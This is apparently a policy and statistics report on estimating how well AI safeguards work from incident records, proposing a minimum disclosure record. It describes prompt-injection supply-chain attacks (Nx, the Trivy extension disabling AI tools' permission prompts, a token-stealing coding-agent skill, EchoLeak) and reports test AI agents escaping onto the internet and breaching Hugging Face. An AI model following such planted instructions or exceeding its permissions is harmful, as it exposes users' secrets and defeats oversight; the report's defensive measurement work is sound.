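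The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an agent reads text containing an attacker's instructions. By their mapping, the benchmark covers company assistants, browser agents and coding agents, which are three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces (the parts of a system through which things can go wrong). It has no cases for several other surfaces, including plugins and an agent's stored memory, and none for failures without an attacker. A safeguard's success rate on InjecAgent is therefore also based on a selected set of attacks.

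### The Nx victims nobody could see

The Nx malware uploaded secrets only if the machine had both a GitHub token and GitHub's command-line program. Wiz counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked this way. It adds that an unknown, larger group may have run the malware, which would have collected their secrets and saved them to disk without uploading them.

Whether this filter biases an estimate depends on the outcome being measured. The malware uploaded what it had whether or not the AI tools complied, so the filter doesn't directly favour refusals or compliance. The refusal rates describe only people who used GitHub from the command line, and other people's tools may have behaved differently. Comparing two tools on the same visible machine is still valid.

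For theft, the filter removes every case in which a safeguard worked. Suppose the malware ran on 1,000 machines, 400 of which had a sandbox meant to keep it away from GitHub. The sandbox prevented the upload on 380 of those 400, and nothing prevented it on the other 600. The public record would contain 620 machines, 20 with the sandbox and 600 without. The recorded theft rate would be 100% for both groups, even though the sandbox stopped 95% of the thefts on the machines that had it.

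This record exists because the attackers sent the stolen data to the victims' own GitHub accounts. They had apparently used a public web service to receive the stolen Nx publishing token, but that service limits anonymous users to 100 records, too few for an attack of this size. Wiz thinks they chose the victims' accounts to avoid setting up infrastructure that might expose them. If they had used a private server, outsiders would have had no leaks to study, and many victims might not have known they were affected. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and for the vast majority, that contact was the first sign that the attack had affected them.

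### The Trivy extension that left no leaks

Six months later, a similar attack left no public leaks. The hackerbot-claw attacker took over the repository of Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. A malicious version of Trivy's add-on for code editors then appeared on Open VSX, a public marketplace for such add-ons. This version started five AI tools (Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro) with options meant to switch off their permission prompts.

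Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, describes two malicious versions published on 27 and 28 February. The first contained instructions for the tools to collect passwords and other sensitive data and send them out through every channel they could find. The second contained instructions for them to write a report and upload it to a repository with a fixed name in the victim's GitHub account. Neither Robert nor Cohen found a public repository with that name.

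It would be tempting to conclude that all five tools refused, but there are several other explanations:

- Perhaps nobody installed the add-on. It was available for about 34 hours, and Robert found no published installation figures. A download count might not have settled the matter. After an earlier attack through Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation said that a reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of affected users, partly because bots had inflated the count.
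- The tools may have failed for other reasons. Cohen thinks it most likely that their permission systems or the startup options got in the way, but has no confirmation.
- The data may have left by another route. The first version could have sent passwords by email or chat, which outsiders can't search. The official American record of the flaw, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, names only this first version, which didn't use the fixed repository name.
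- A tool may have made the repository private, in which case outsiders couldn't see it.

The number of installations determines how much the missing leaks can tell us. Suppose 1,000 people installed the second version, half had a working AI tool, and half of those were also logged in to GitHub. That gives 250 machines on which a leak could have appeared. If every leak would have been public and the machines were independent, finding none would put the 95% upper bound on the compliance rate at

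$$1-0.05^{1/250}\approx 1.2\%.$$

With only 20 installations, there would be five such machines and the bound would be 45%. If there were no installations, we could learn nothing about the tools from the absence of leaks.

In the Nx attack, even refusals became public, but the Trivy add-on relied on the AI tools to do the uploading and discarded whatever they printed. A machine where the AI tool refused therefore looked the same from outside as one that never had the add-on.

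### Selecting on the outcome without spoiling the comparison

A set of records can over-represent successful attacks and still be useful if it does so equally with and without the safeguard. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, where they include most of the people who have a disease but only a small sample of those who don't. This works because they compare the groups using the odds ratio.

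Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on guarded deployments and 1,000 on unguarded ones, and succeed 100 and 400 times. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, and the odds ratio compares the two:

$$\frac{100/900}{400/600}\approx 0.17$$

Now suppose the record contains every success but only 10% of the failures. The success rates become 53% and 87%, both far too high. The odds ratio stays the same, because the sampling divides both numbers of failures by ten:

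$$\frac{100/90}{400/60}\approx 0.17$$

The method fails if the share of recorded failures differs between the groups. A guarded deployment may log each attack that it blocks, while a failed attack on an unguarded one leaves nothing behind. If the record contains 20% of guarded failures but only 2% of unguarded ones, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{100/180}{400/12}\approx 0.017,$$

which makes the safeguard look ten times as strong on this measure as it is.

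In general, let $q$ be the reporting probability for each of the four kinds of attempt, with $G$ for guarded, $U$ for unguarded, $S$ for success and $F$ for failure. Then

$$\text{recorded odds ratio}=\text{true odds ratio}\times\frac{q_{GS}\,q_{UF}}{q_{GF}\,q_{US}}.$$

The fraction equals 1 whenever successes are over-reported by the same factor in both groups. One lab can report five times as many incidents as another without affecting the odds ratio, as long as it reports five times as many of both failures and successes. But the odds can't be calculated if a database contains no failures.

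The analyst also can't calculate $\Delta$, the difference in success rates, from the odds ratio without knowing how often attacks succeed when the safeguard is absent. In the example, that rate is 40%, so an odds ratio of 0.17 means a fall to 10%, and the safeguard stops 30 attacks per 100 attempts. If the rate were only 4%, the same odds ratio would mean a fall to 0.7%, and the safeguard would stop about three per 100.

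### Measuring seat belts from fatal crashes alone

Traffic researchers have worked for decades with a similarly selected record, the American database of fatal crashes, which includes a crash only if somebody died. Evans (2001) points out in *Age and Fatality Risk from Similar Severity Impacts* that if a crash in the database involved only the driver, the driver is dead, since otherwise the crash would not be there. Such crashes can't show whether seat belts help, just as a list of successful attacks can't show whether a safeguard works.

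Counting deaths among all belted and unbelted drivers doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups drive differently. In *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), Evans averages seven estimates and finds that unbelted drivers get into crashes 53% more often.

His solution, double-pair comparison, uses cars with two people in them, at least one of whom died. The passenger shows how severe the crashes were, and the driver's risk is measured against the passenger's. Kahane (2018), in *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases*, works through the method with crashes from 1977 to 1985. In these cars the front passenger wore no belt:

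| | Drivers killed | Passengers killed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver without a belt | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.983 |
| Driver with a belt | 288 | 589 | 0.489 |

Unbelted drivers died about as often as their passengers, while belted drivers died about half as often. The estimated reduction in a driver's risk of death is

$$1-\frac{0.489}{0.983}\approx 50.3\%.$$

Repeating the calculation with belted passengers gives 50.1%. *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities* (Evans, 1986) combined 46 such estimates for drivers and front passengers and got 41%, with a standard error of 4 points.

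The method works because crashes that both people survived would add nothing to either count of deaths. If $N$ crashes of a given kind occur, including those that never enter the database, and the driver and passenger die with probabilities $p_D$ and $p_P$, the ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths is about $Np_D/Np_P = p_D/p_P$, because the unknown $N$ cancels out.

An AI version could use malware that gives the same request to two tools on each machine and leaves a public record if at least one complies. Suppose tool A has a new safeguard on some machines but not on others, while tool B is the same everywhere. These numbers are invented:

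| | Leaks by A | Leaks by B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without the safeguard | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| A with the safeguard | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |

We can estimate that the safeguard reduces A's compliance by $1-0.50/0.90$, or 44%, even though nobody knows how many machines had two refusals. The estimate is imprecise even with 280 leaks, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 67%. Because $N$ cancels, the method gives only the relative reduction, not how many attacks the safeguard stopped per 100.

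The record would have to show which tool produced each leak and whether A had the safeguard at the time. Every leak by either tool would need the same chance of being recorded, and one tool's answer must not affect the other's. The Trivy add-on would have violated these conditions if it had produced any leaks, because all five tools were supposed to use the same repository name. A GitHub account can have only one repository with a given name, so the first tool to succeed could have blocked or hidden the others.

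B must also behave the same whether or not A has the safeguard. Evans faced this problem when he compared drivers of different ages, because older drivers tend to have older passengers, who die more easily, so he matched passengers by age and sex. For AI tools, a precaution that protects A and B equally would cancel out, but an owner who adds a safeguard to A may also restrict B separately. B would then leak less often on the machines where A has the safeguard, making the safeguard look weaker than it is.

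Seat-belt research also shows that misreporting can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. After American states made belts compulsory, drivers who survived a crash had a reason to tell the police they had worn one. In crashes from 2002 for which investigators had data from the car's automatic recorder, belt use was 94% according to police reports but 60% according to the recorders. In an example Kahane gives, belts actually halve the risk of death, but the estimated reduction is 67% if a quarter of unbelted survivors say they wore one. American regulators therefore adjust their estimates downwards, and their official figure for drivers of passenger cars is 45%.

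Companies could misreport which AI safeguards were on during an attack. A company that fended off an attack might credit a safeguard that was switched off, making that safeguard look more effective than it is. A breached company might claim to have had every recommended safeguard in place to avoid blame, making the safeguards look less effective. Investigators could check these claims against automatic logs of the settings at the time of the attack, much as they use the recorders in cars after a crash.

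### Comparing patients who test positive and negative

Vaccine researchers often study only people who went to a clinic with symptoms. In the test-negative design, everyone with a fever and a cough, say, takes a flu test. Those who test positive are the cases and those who test negative, who are ill with something else, are the comparison group. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* gives the formula

$$\text{vaccine effectiveness}=1-\text{OR},$$

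where OR is the odds of vaccination among people who tested positive divided by the odds among those who tested negative, after adjustment for confounders. The design is useful because vaccinated people may be quicker to see a doctor. As *Estimating protection afforded by prior infection in preventing reinfection* explains, it reduces this bias by comparing only people who sought care.

A security company could try something similar with clients who call for help after a theft of passwords. Suppose it investigates 400 thefts and finds that 100 began with a hijacked AI agent and 300 with ordinary malware. The clients had a certain AI safeguard in 20 of the first group and 150 of the second. The odds ratio is

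$$\frac{20/80}{150/150}=0.25,$$

so the safeguard's estimated effectiveness against hijacking is 75%. The company wouldn't need to know how many clients nobody attacked, but it would have to find the cause of each theft and record whether the safeguard was running beforehand. Clients with and without the safeguard would also need to face the same mix of the two kinds of attack.

The central assumption for vaccines is that a flu vaccine doesn't affect other illnesses that cause fever and cough. Likewise, the AI safeguard must not affect thefts by ordinary malware. Displacement would break this assumption. If attackers who can't hijack a guarded agent switch to malware and rob another 30 clients who have the safeguard, the comparison group grows to 180 clients with the safeguard and 150 without. The estimated effectiveness then rises to 79%, even though the attackers still robbed those 30 clients.

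A safeguard that raises an alarm causes the opposite error. If its alarms double the chance that a guarded client notices a hijacking and calls for help, the first group contains 40 guarded clients instead of 20, and the estimated effectiveness falls to 50%. If the alarms made clients equally likely to notice both kinds of theft, the error would cancel out.

*Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources* notes that the traditional design measures protection only against infection with symptoms. The AI version would likewise measure protection only against hijackings that a client noticed. A safeguard that merely made thefts harder to notice would therefore look effective.

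## Records that AI developers would need to publish

Correcting for the selective recording of incidents requires facts that outsiders rarely have, such as which safeguards were running during an attack and who noticed it first. AI developers have many of these facts in their logs or could collect them. Publishing a fairly short list of them would be enough to compare safeguards across incidents.

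### A minimum record

Each row below is one field in the record of an attempt. When an attacker sends thousands of similar requests, one record can cover the whole group, as long as the model, the access route and the safeguards stayed the same.

| Field | Why a comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Campaign identifier, shared between companies | Shows that 1,000 attempts came from one attacker, and that an attacker blocked by one company went on to another |
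| Time of the first and last attempt | Places the attempts before or after a change in safeguards, and shows how long a refusal delayed the attacker |
| Model version | Versions of one model can differ greatly in how often they refuse |
| Access route (chat app, developer interface, coding tool, another company's product) | Safeguards and users both differ between routes |
| Safeguards active at the time, taken from automatic logs | Defines the groups to compare, including any accounts in a holdout |
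| Number of attempts, including failures | Gives the success rate per attempt and shows how persistent the attacker was |
| Furthest stage reached (request, compliance, completed task, harm) | Keeps the different meanings of success apart |
| Safeguard that acted, and when | Separates a refusal from a ban, a sandbox or an expired login |
| Final harm | A refusal doesn't prove that nobody was harmed |
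| How the case was found, and who found it first | Separates a rise in misuse from better detection |
| Denominator: users, sessions or deployments with the same model, route and safeguards | Turns a count into a rate |

Developers would need to publish the number of users with and without each safeguard, because a company-wide total isn't enough to calculate the incident rate for each group. Suppose a provider with 10 million users reports 40 incidents on accounts with a new classifier and 60 on accounts without it. If 8 million users had the classifier, the rates are 5 per million with it and 30 per million without it. If only 2 million had it, the rates are 20 and 7.5, and the classifier looks harmful.

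The attempt count will also miss every attempt that nobody noticed. A provider could estimate how many there were by having reviewers check a random sample of the sessions that its monitoring did not flag. If it has 10 million unflagged sessions a month, and reviewers find five cases of misuse in a sample of 50,000, each case stands for 200, so monitoring missed about 1,000 that month. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 320 to 2,300.

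Some entries will be guesses, especially those about harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whoever fills in a report should mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. This matters most for the harm field, where an analyst might otherwise read a blank as "none".

### A refusal that came too late

Refusal and harm need separate fields because a model can refuse after the damage is done. For example, AI coding agents load sets of instructions, called skills, to do particular jobs. In *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026), Datadog Security Labs reports finding a skill called Clawsights, which offered to rank people by how much they used Claude Code. Its instructions were to fetch the user's GitHub token and send it to the skill's operators along with the usage figures.

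Datadog's researchers tested the skill with Claude Opus 4.6 after changing the upload address to one they controlled. Claude recognised the theft and refused. The researchers then wrote a variant using a Claude Code feature that adds up-to-date information to a skill by running certain commands before the model reads anything. This variant sent the token off the machine before Claude said it would not run the skill. In later tests, Opus 4.7 carried out the original instructions without noticing the theft.

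| Test | Claude's response | Token sent |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, Opus 4.6 | Refused | No |
| Variant that runs commands first | Refused | Yes |
| Original instructions, Opus 4.7 | Carried them out | Apparently yes |

The first and second tests would look the same in a record that has a field for refusal but none for harm. If half of all attackers used the variant and Claude always refused, the record would show a refusal rate of 100% while half of the attacks succeeded. With only the harm field, the second and third tests would look the same, although they need different remedies. Better training might have helped Opus 4.7, but it couldn't have stopped the variant, because the commands ran before the model could intervene. A setting that prevents skills from running commands in this way does stop the variant, and Datadog Security Labs recommends it to organisations.

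The second test also shows why entries have to come from the log of commands that the software ran. Claude's message implied that the skill had not run, so anyone who filled in the record from the conversation would have wrongly written "refused, no harm".

### What companies publish voluntarily

OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports are the most detailed public accounts of misuse from the companies that can see it, but they are collections of cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to operators in China. One group wrote social media posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI banned both groups and found that most of the posts attracted little or no attention.

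The report doesn't give the number of accounts, requests or refusals. It says ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but not how often the operators asked or whether they posted such attacks anyway. In another case, a user asked for the design of a system to monitor people's posts, and ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but offered no ideas for collecting it. A yes-or-no field for compliance couldn't describe this partial help, but the stage field could if companies agreed on how to classify it.

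Anthropic's September 2026 report includes more figures, such as the share of the Iranian actor's direct requests that Claude refused, but they vary from case to case and can't be combined into a rate.

Both companies also publish periodic totals. Anthropic counts the accounts it has banned, and OpenAI counts the reports of child sexual abuse material it has sent to the American clearinghouse. Unlike the case studies, these totals cover everyone the companies caught. But the number of banned accounts can differ from the number of attackers, and it isn't broken down by model or safeguard.

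### What the laws require

Three laws that oblige developers to report incidents matter most here, though only two were in force in early December 2026:

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | The EU's AI Office, for the most capable general-purpose models | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
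| Normal deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Publication | The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the reports | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

The EU's definition of a serious incident is the broadest. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Sidhu and colleagues give its deadlines as two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for everything else. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main ones. Most misuse of chatbots and coding tools would fall under the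 rule for general-purpose models.

California's law covers only "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York uses the same definition. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a risk is catastrophic there if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

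None of the misuse cases in this report clearly meets that standard. The Nx attack, the Aurora break-ins and the Mexican breach are not known to have killed or injured anyone, and no published estimate puts the damage from any of them near a billion dollars. Grok's images of women and children might count as a breach of fundamental rights in the EU, but probably not in California, so the same event can appear in one official count and not in another.

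An incident in summer 2026 showed how high the threshold for reporting is. AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". LawAI analysed the law after the breach and concluded that three of the four categories don't apply and that it is doubtful whether the fourth does. The breach wasn't misuse, because nobody had ordered it, but the same threshold would apply if a person had used AI to do the same damage. OpenAI had opposed the law but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

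The text of the law on Counsel Stack lists four items for a report of a qualifying incident: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. IRMI lists the same four for New York. Neither law requires developers to report the safeguards, the model version or the number of attempts, though a developer could describe the safeguards in the plain statement.

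Both states exempt the individual reports from public records laws, so the reports stay confidential. California's first yearly summary is due in 2027 and New York's, according to PolicyRisk, in 2028. Because the summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, they won't allow comparisons between companies. They may also contain very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether safeguards prevented them, companies failed to report them, or none was serious enough to report.

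The rules could still improve. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York's office can make its own rules, including requirements for follow-up reports after an incident. Such rules may be the easiest way to get more of the minimum record into an existing system, though only for incidents above the threshold.

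### Two proposals for fuller reports

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes records that would let an investigator work out why an agent caused harm. An incident report should state the exact version of the model and the surrounding system, list the tools the agent could use, and include logs with the sensitive parts removed. The developer should keep complete logs of both the model and the software around it for investigators who ask for them. If someone used Datadog's variant in a real theft, those logs would show that the token had been sent out before the refusal.

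EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, illustrates the need for detailed records. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public notices don't show whether Copilot misidentified those instructions as its user's request, or correctly identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway. The first failure calls for better separation of sources and the second for better training, so a list of incidents that combined the two would be a poor guide to which safeguard to improve.

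Ezell and colleagues also report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' conversations for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. This is sensible for privacy, but it creates survivorship bias in the company's records, because attempts that the safeguards caught can stay on file for two years while successful ones that nobody noticed are deleted after 30 days. Suppose 100 attempts succeed unnoticed in January and monitoring flags another 100 that failed. An analyst checking the files in June would find 100 failures and no successes. A company could avoid this by running the random check on unflagged sessions before deleting them and keeping only the counts.

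Sidhu and colleagues offer a report template that is closer to the minimum record. Here it is beside OpenAI's June report and the four items that California and New York require:

| Field | OpenAI, June 2026 | California and New York | Template by Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign identifier | OpenAI's own name for it | No | Incident number from the authority |
| Time | In part | Date | Start, detection and end |
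| Model version | No | No | Required |
| Access route | ChatGPT | Only whether use was internal | Optional |
| Safeguards active | No | No | Optional |
| Number of attempts | No | No | No |
| Stage reached | For some requests | No separate field | Free text |
| Safeguard that acted | Some refusals, and bans | No | No separate field |
| Final harm | Attention the posts received | As a reason for reporting | Type required, numbers optional |
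| How found | No | No | Date of detection only |
| Denominator | No | No | No |

None of the three includes the number of attempts or a denominator. That omission is reasonable in Sidhu and colleagues' template, which is for reporting one incident at a time, because the reporter may be a user who can't know how many similar attacks failed. Only the developer could supply those figures, probably in a separate periodic report. Making the safeguards entry optional is harder to defend, because companies would presumably fill it in only when a safeguard had worked.

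The monitoring guidelines from Sidhu and colleagues call for developers to keep a dated log of every change to a system's safety layers, which could supply part of the missing information. An analyst who knows the model version and the time of an attack could use the log to look up which safeguards were running. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many. If records include a campaign identifier and an attempt count, the analyst can decide.

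### Crash reports without miles

The United States requires companies to report certain crashes of cars that partly or fully drive themselves, but not how far the cars travel with those systems on, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. The requirement dates from 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which such a system had been in use shortly before. The agency's first figures for driver-assistance systems, released in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months, including 273 reported by Tesla and 90 by Honda.

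The regulator warned that the figures did not account for how many cars each company had on the road or how far they had travelled. The published counts were therefore compatible with very different crash rates. If drivers covered the same distance with each company's system, Tesla's crashed three times as often as Honda's. If drivers covered three times the distance with Tesla's system, the two rates were almost equal, and if they covered nine times the distance, Tesla's rate was a third of Honda's.

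The companies also differed in how they learned about crashes. Many Teslas send data to the manufacturer automatically, while other companies relied more on customer complaints, so Tesla crashes were probably more likely to be reported. Adjusting for mileage alone would not have corrected for this difference. A law that requires AI companies to report misuse would have the same weakness if one company monitors its accounts closely and another barely monitors them.

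California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage as well as their collisions, which shows that a regulator can collect both. AI systems have no single equivalent of the mile. Ten minutes of conversation gives an attacker much less opportunity than ten minutes in which an agent reads strangers' emails and runs commands. Developers could reasonably count sessions for chatbots and tasks for agents, with the tasks split by what the agent was allowed to do. Miles are far better than no measure at all, even though a mile in a city is riskier than one on an empty road.

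### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose attackers succeed 25% of the time without a new classifier and 15% of the time with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group must contain about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.25\times 0.75+0.15\times 0.85\big]}{(0.25-0.15)^2}\approx 247$$

independent attempts. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Smaller differences need far more data, because the difference is squared. Telling 25% from 20% takes about 1,090 attempts per group. If the outcome is harm to a victim and it follows only 0.25% or 0.15% of attempts, the requirement rises to more than 31,000 per group.

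Few known incidents are this large. Even in the attack on Nx, one of the most widely used packages of its kind, GitGuardian counted only 366 systems. Comparing two equal groups of those systems would have had about a 67% chance of revealing a difference between 25% and 15%.

Correlation between one attacker's attempts raises the requirement further. If every campaign makes $m$ attempts and the correlation is again $\rho$, each group needs $n\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$ attempts. With a correlation of 0.1, this gives:

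| Attempts per campaign | Attempts needed per group | Campaigns needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247 | 247 |
| 10 | 469 | 47 |
| 100 | 2,692 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 24,922 | 25 |

The comparison needs at least 25 campaigns in each condition, however many requests each attacker sends. That minimum is $n\rho$, so it rises to about 124 if the correlation is 0.5. The formula somewhat underestimates the number needed when there are so few campaigns, and it assumes that each campaign faces only one of the two conditions. If the same attacker sends the same requests to both, as the Nx malware did with different tools, a paired comparison can use fewer campaigns.

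OpenAI's June report describes two campaigns. The company surely knows of many more, but a single developer may need years to collect 50 that are similar enough to compare, and by then its models will have changed several times. Pooling cases from several companies would be faster, which is the main argument for a common format. It would also make the shared campaign identifier essential, because without it, one attacker who used three companies' models would count as three campaigns.

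### Objections to publication

The minimum record doesn't include prompts or names, so most of what makes conversations private never has to leave the company. A published table could be as simple as this invented one:

| | Campaigns | Attempts | Model complied | Cases with a known victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier off | 48 | 540 | 135 | 14 |
| Classifier on | 52 | 610 | 92 | Fewer than 10 |

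Readers could calculate the compliance rates, 25% and 15%, from the totals without seeing any requests. The company would also have to publish a standard error that allows for clustering, since totals don't show how outcomes varied between campaigns. Hiding small counts makes victims harder to recognise, but it also hides the rarest and often worst outcomes, and there is no full solution to that problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered personal details from supposedly anonymised data, so publishing individual records instead would be risky even without names.

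Some large customers have agreements that bar the developer from storing their conversations. The developer could still count blocked requests as they happen, but it couldn't search later for successful misuse it had missed. A fair table would list these accounts separately.

Publication could also show attackers which model or access route is easiest to misuse. Delaying the figures by a year would reduce this danger by giving the company time to fix the weakness or retire the model, and the results would still be useful for judging a type of safeguard. Using broad categories would also help, since outsiders can compare "classifier on" with "classifier off" without knowing what the classifier looks for. Attackers already learn a good deal from their own attempts, as the lab with its 12,000 techniques did, so a year-old table of rates would probably add little. For biological weapons, where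 a single success could be catastrophic, it would be reasonable to give the figures only to a government body.

The commercial objection is stronger. If newspapers rank companies by their published counts, the company with the best monitoring may come last, which would give companies a reason to monitor less. Requiring every company to publish would keep any one from being penalized as the only publisher, but closer monitoring could still make a company look worse. The random check on unflagged sessions would help because it estimates what each company missed, provided every company used the same sample size and the same rules for what counts as misuse. Until such checks exist, publishing pooled results without company names would be better than publishing a misleading ranking.

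A trusted third party, such as a regulator, a statistical office or an independent institute, could pool the records. Companies would send it their records in confidence, and it would match campaigns across companies, calculate the rates and release only the tables. No secure system for sharing detailed incident data existed when Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, and they point out that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse such data. Companies also don't know whether a carefully documented failure could be used against them in court. A law could settle this question by limiting how courts may use the records, though victims would object, with some justification, if this made their cases harder to prove.

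Companies could also improve their figures by changing definitions instead of safeguards. Suppose a model gives full help in 15% of attempts and partial help in another 10%. A company could report a success rate of 25% or 15%, depending on whether it counts partial help as success or refusal. The study with 247 attempts per group was designed to detect a difference of that size. Common definitions would have to settle such cases in advance, with examples, and somebody outside the company would have to classify a random sample of the same attempts to check whether the two sets of classifications agree.

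Such an audit is useful only if the auditor may examine the safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI allowed an investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Mission Local reported that their access covered 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor of the minimum record would need access to the logs of safeguard settings and to a sample of sessions chosen by the auditor rather than the company.
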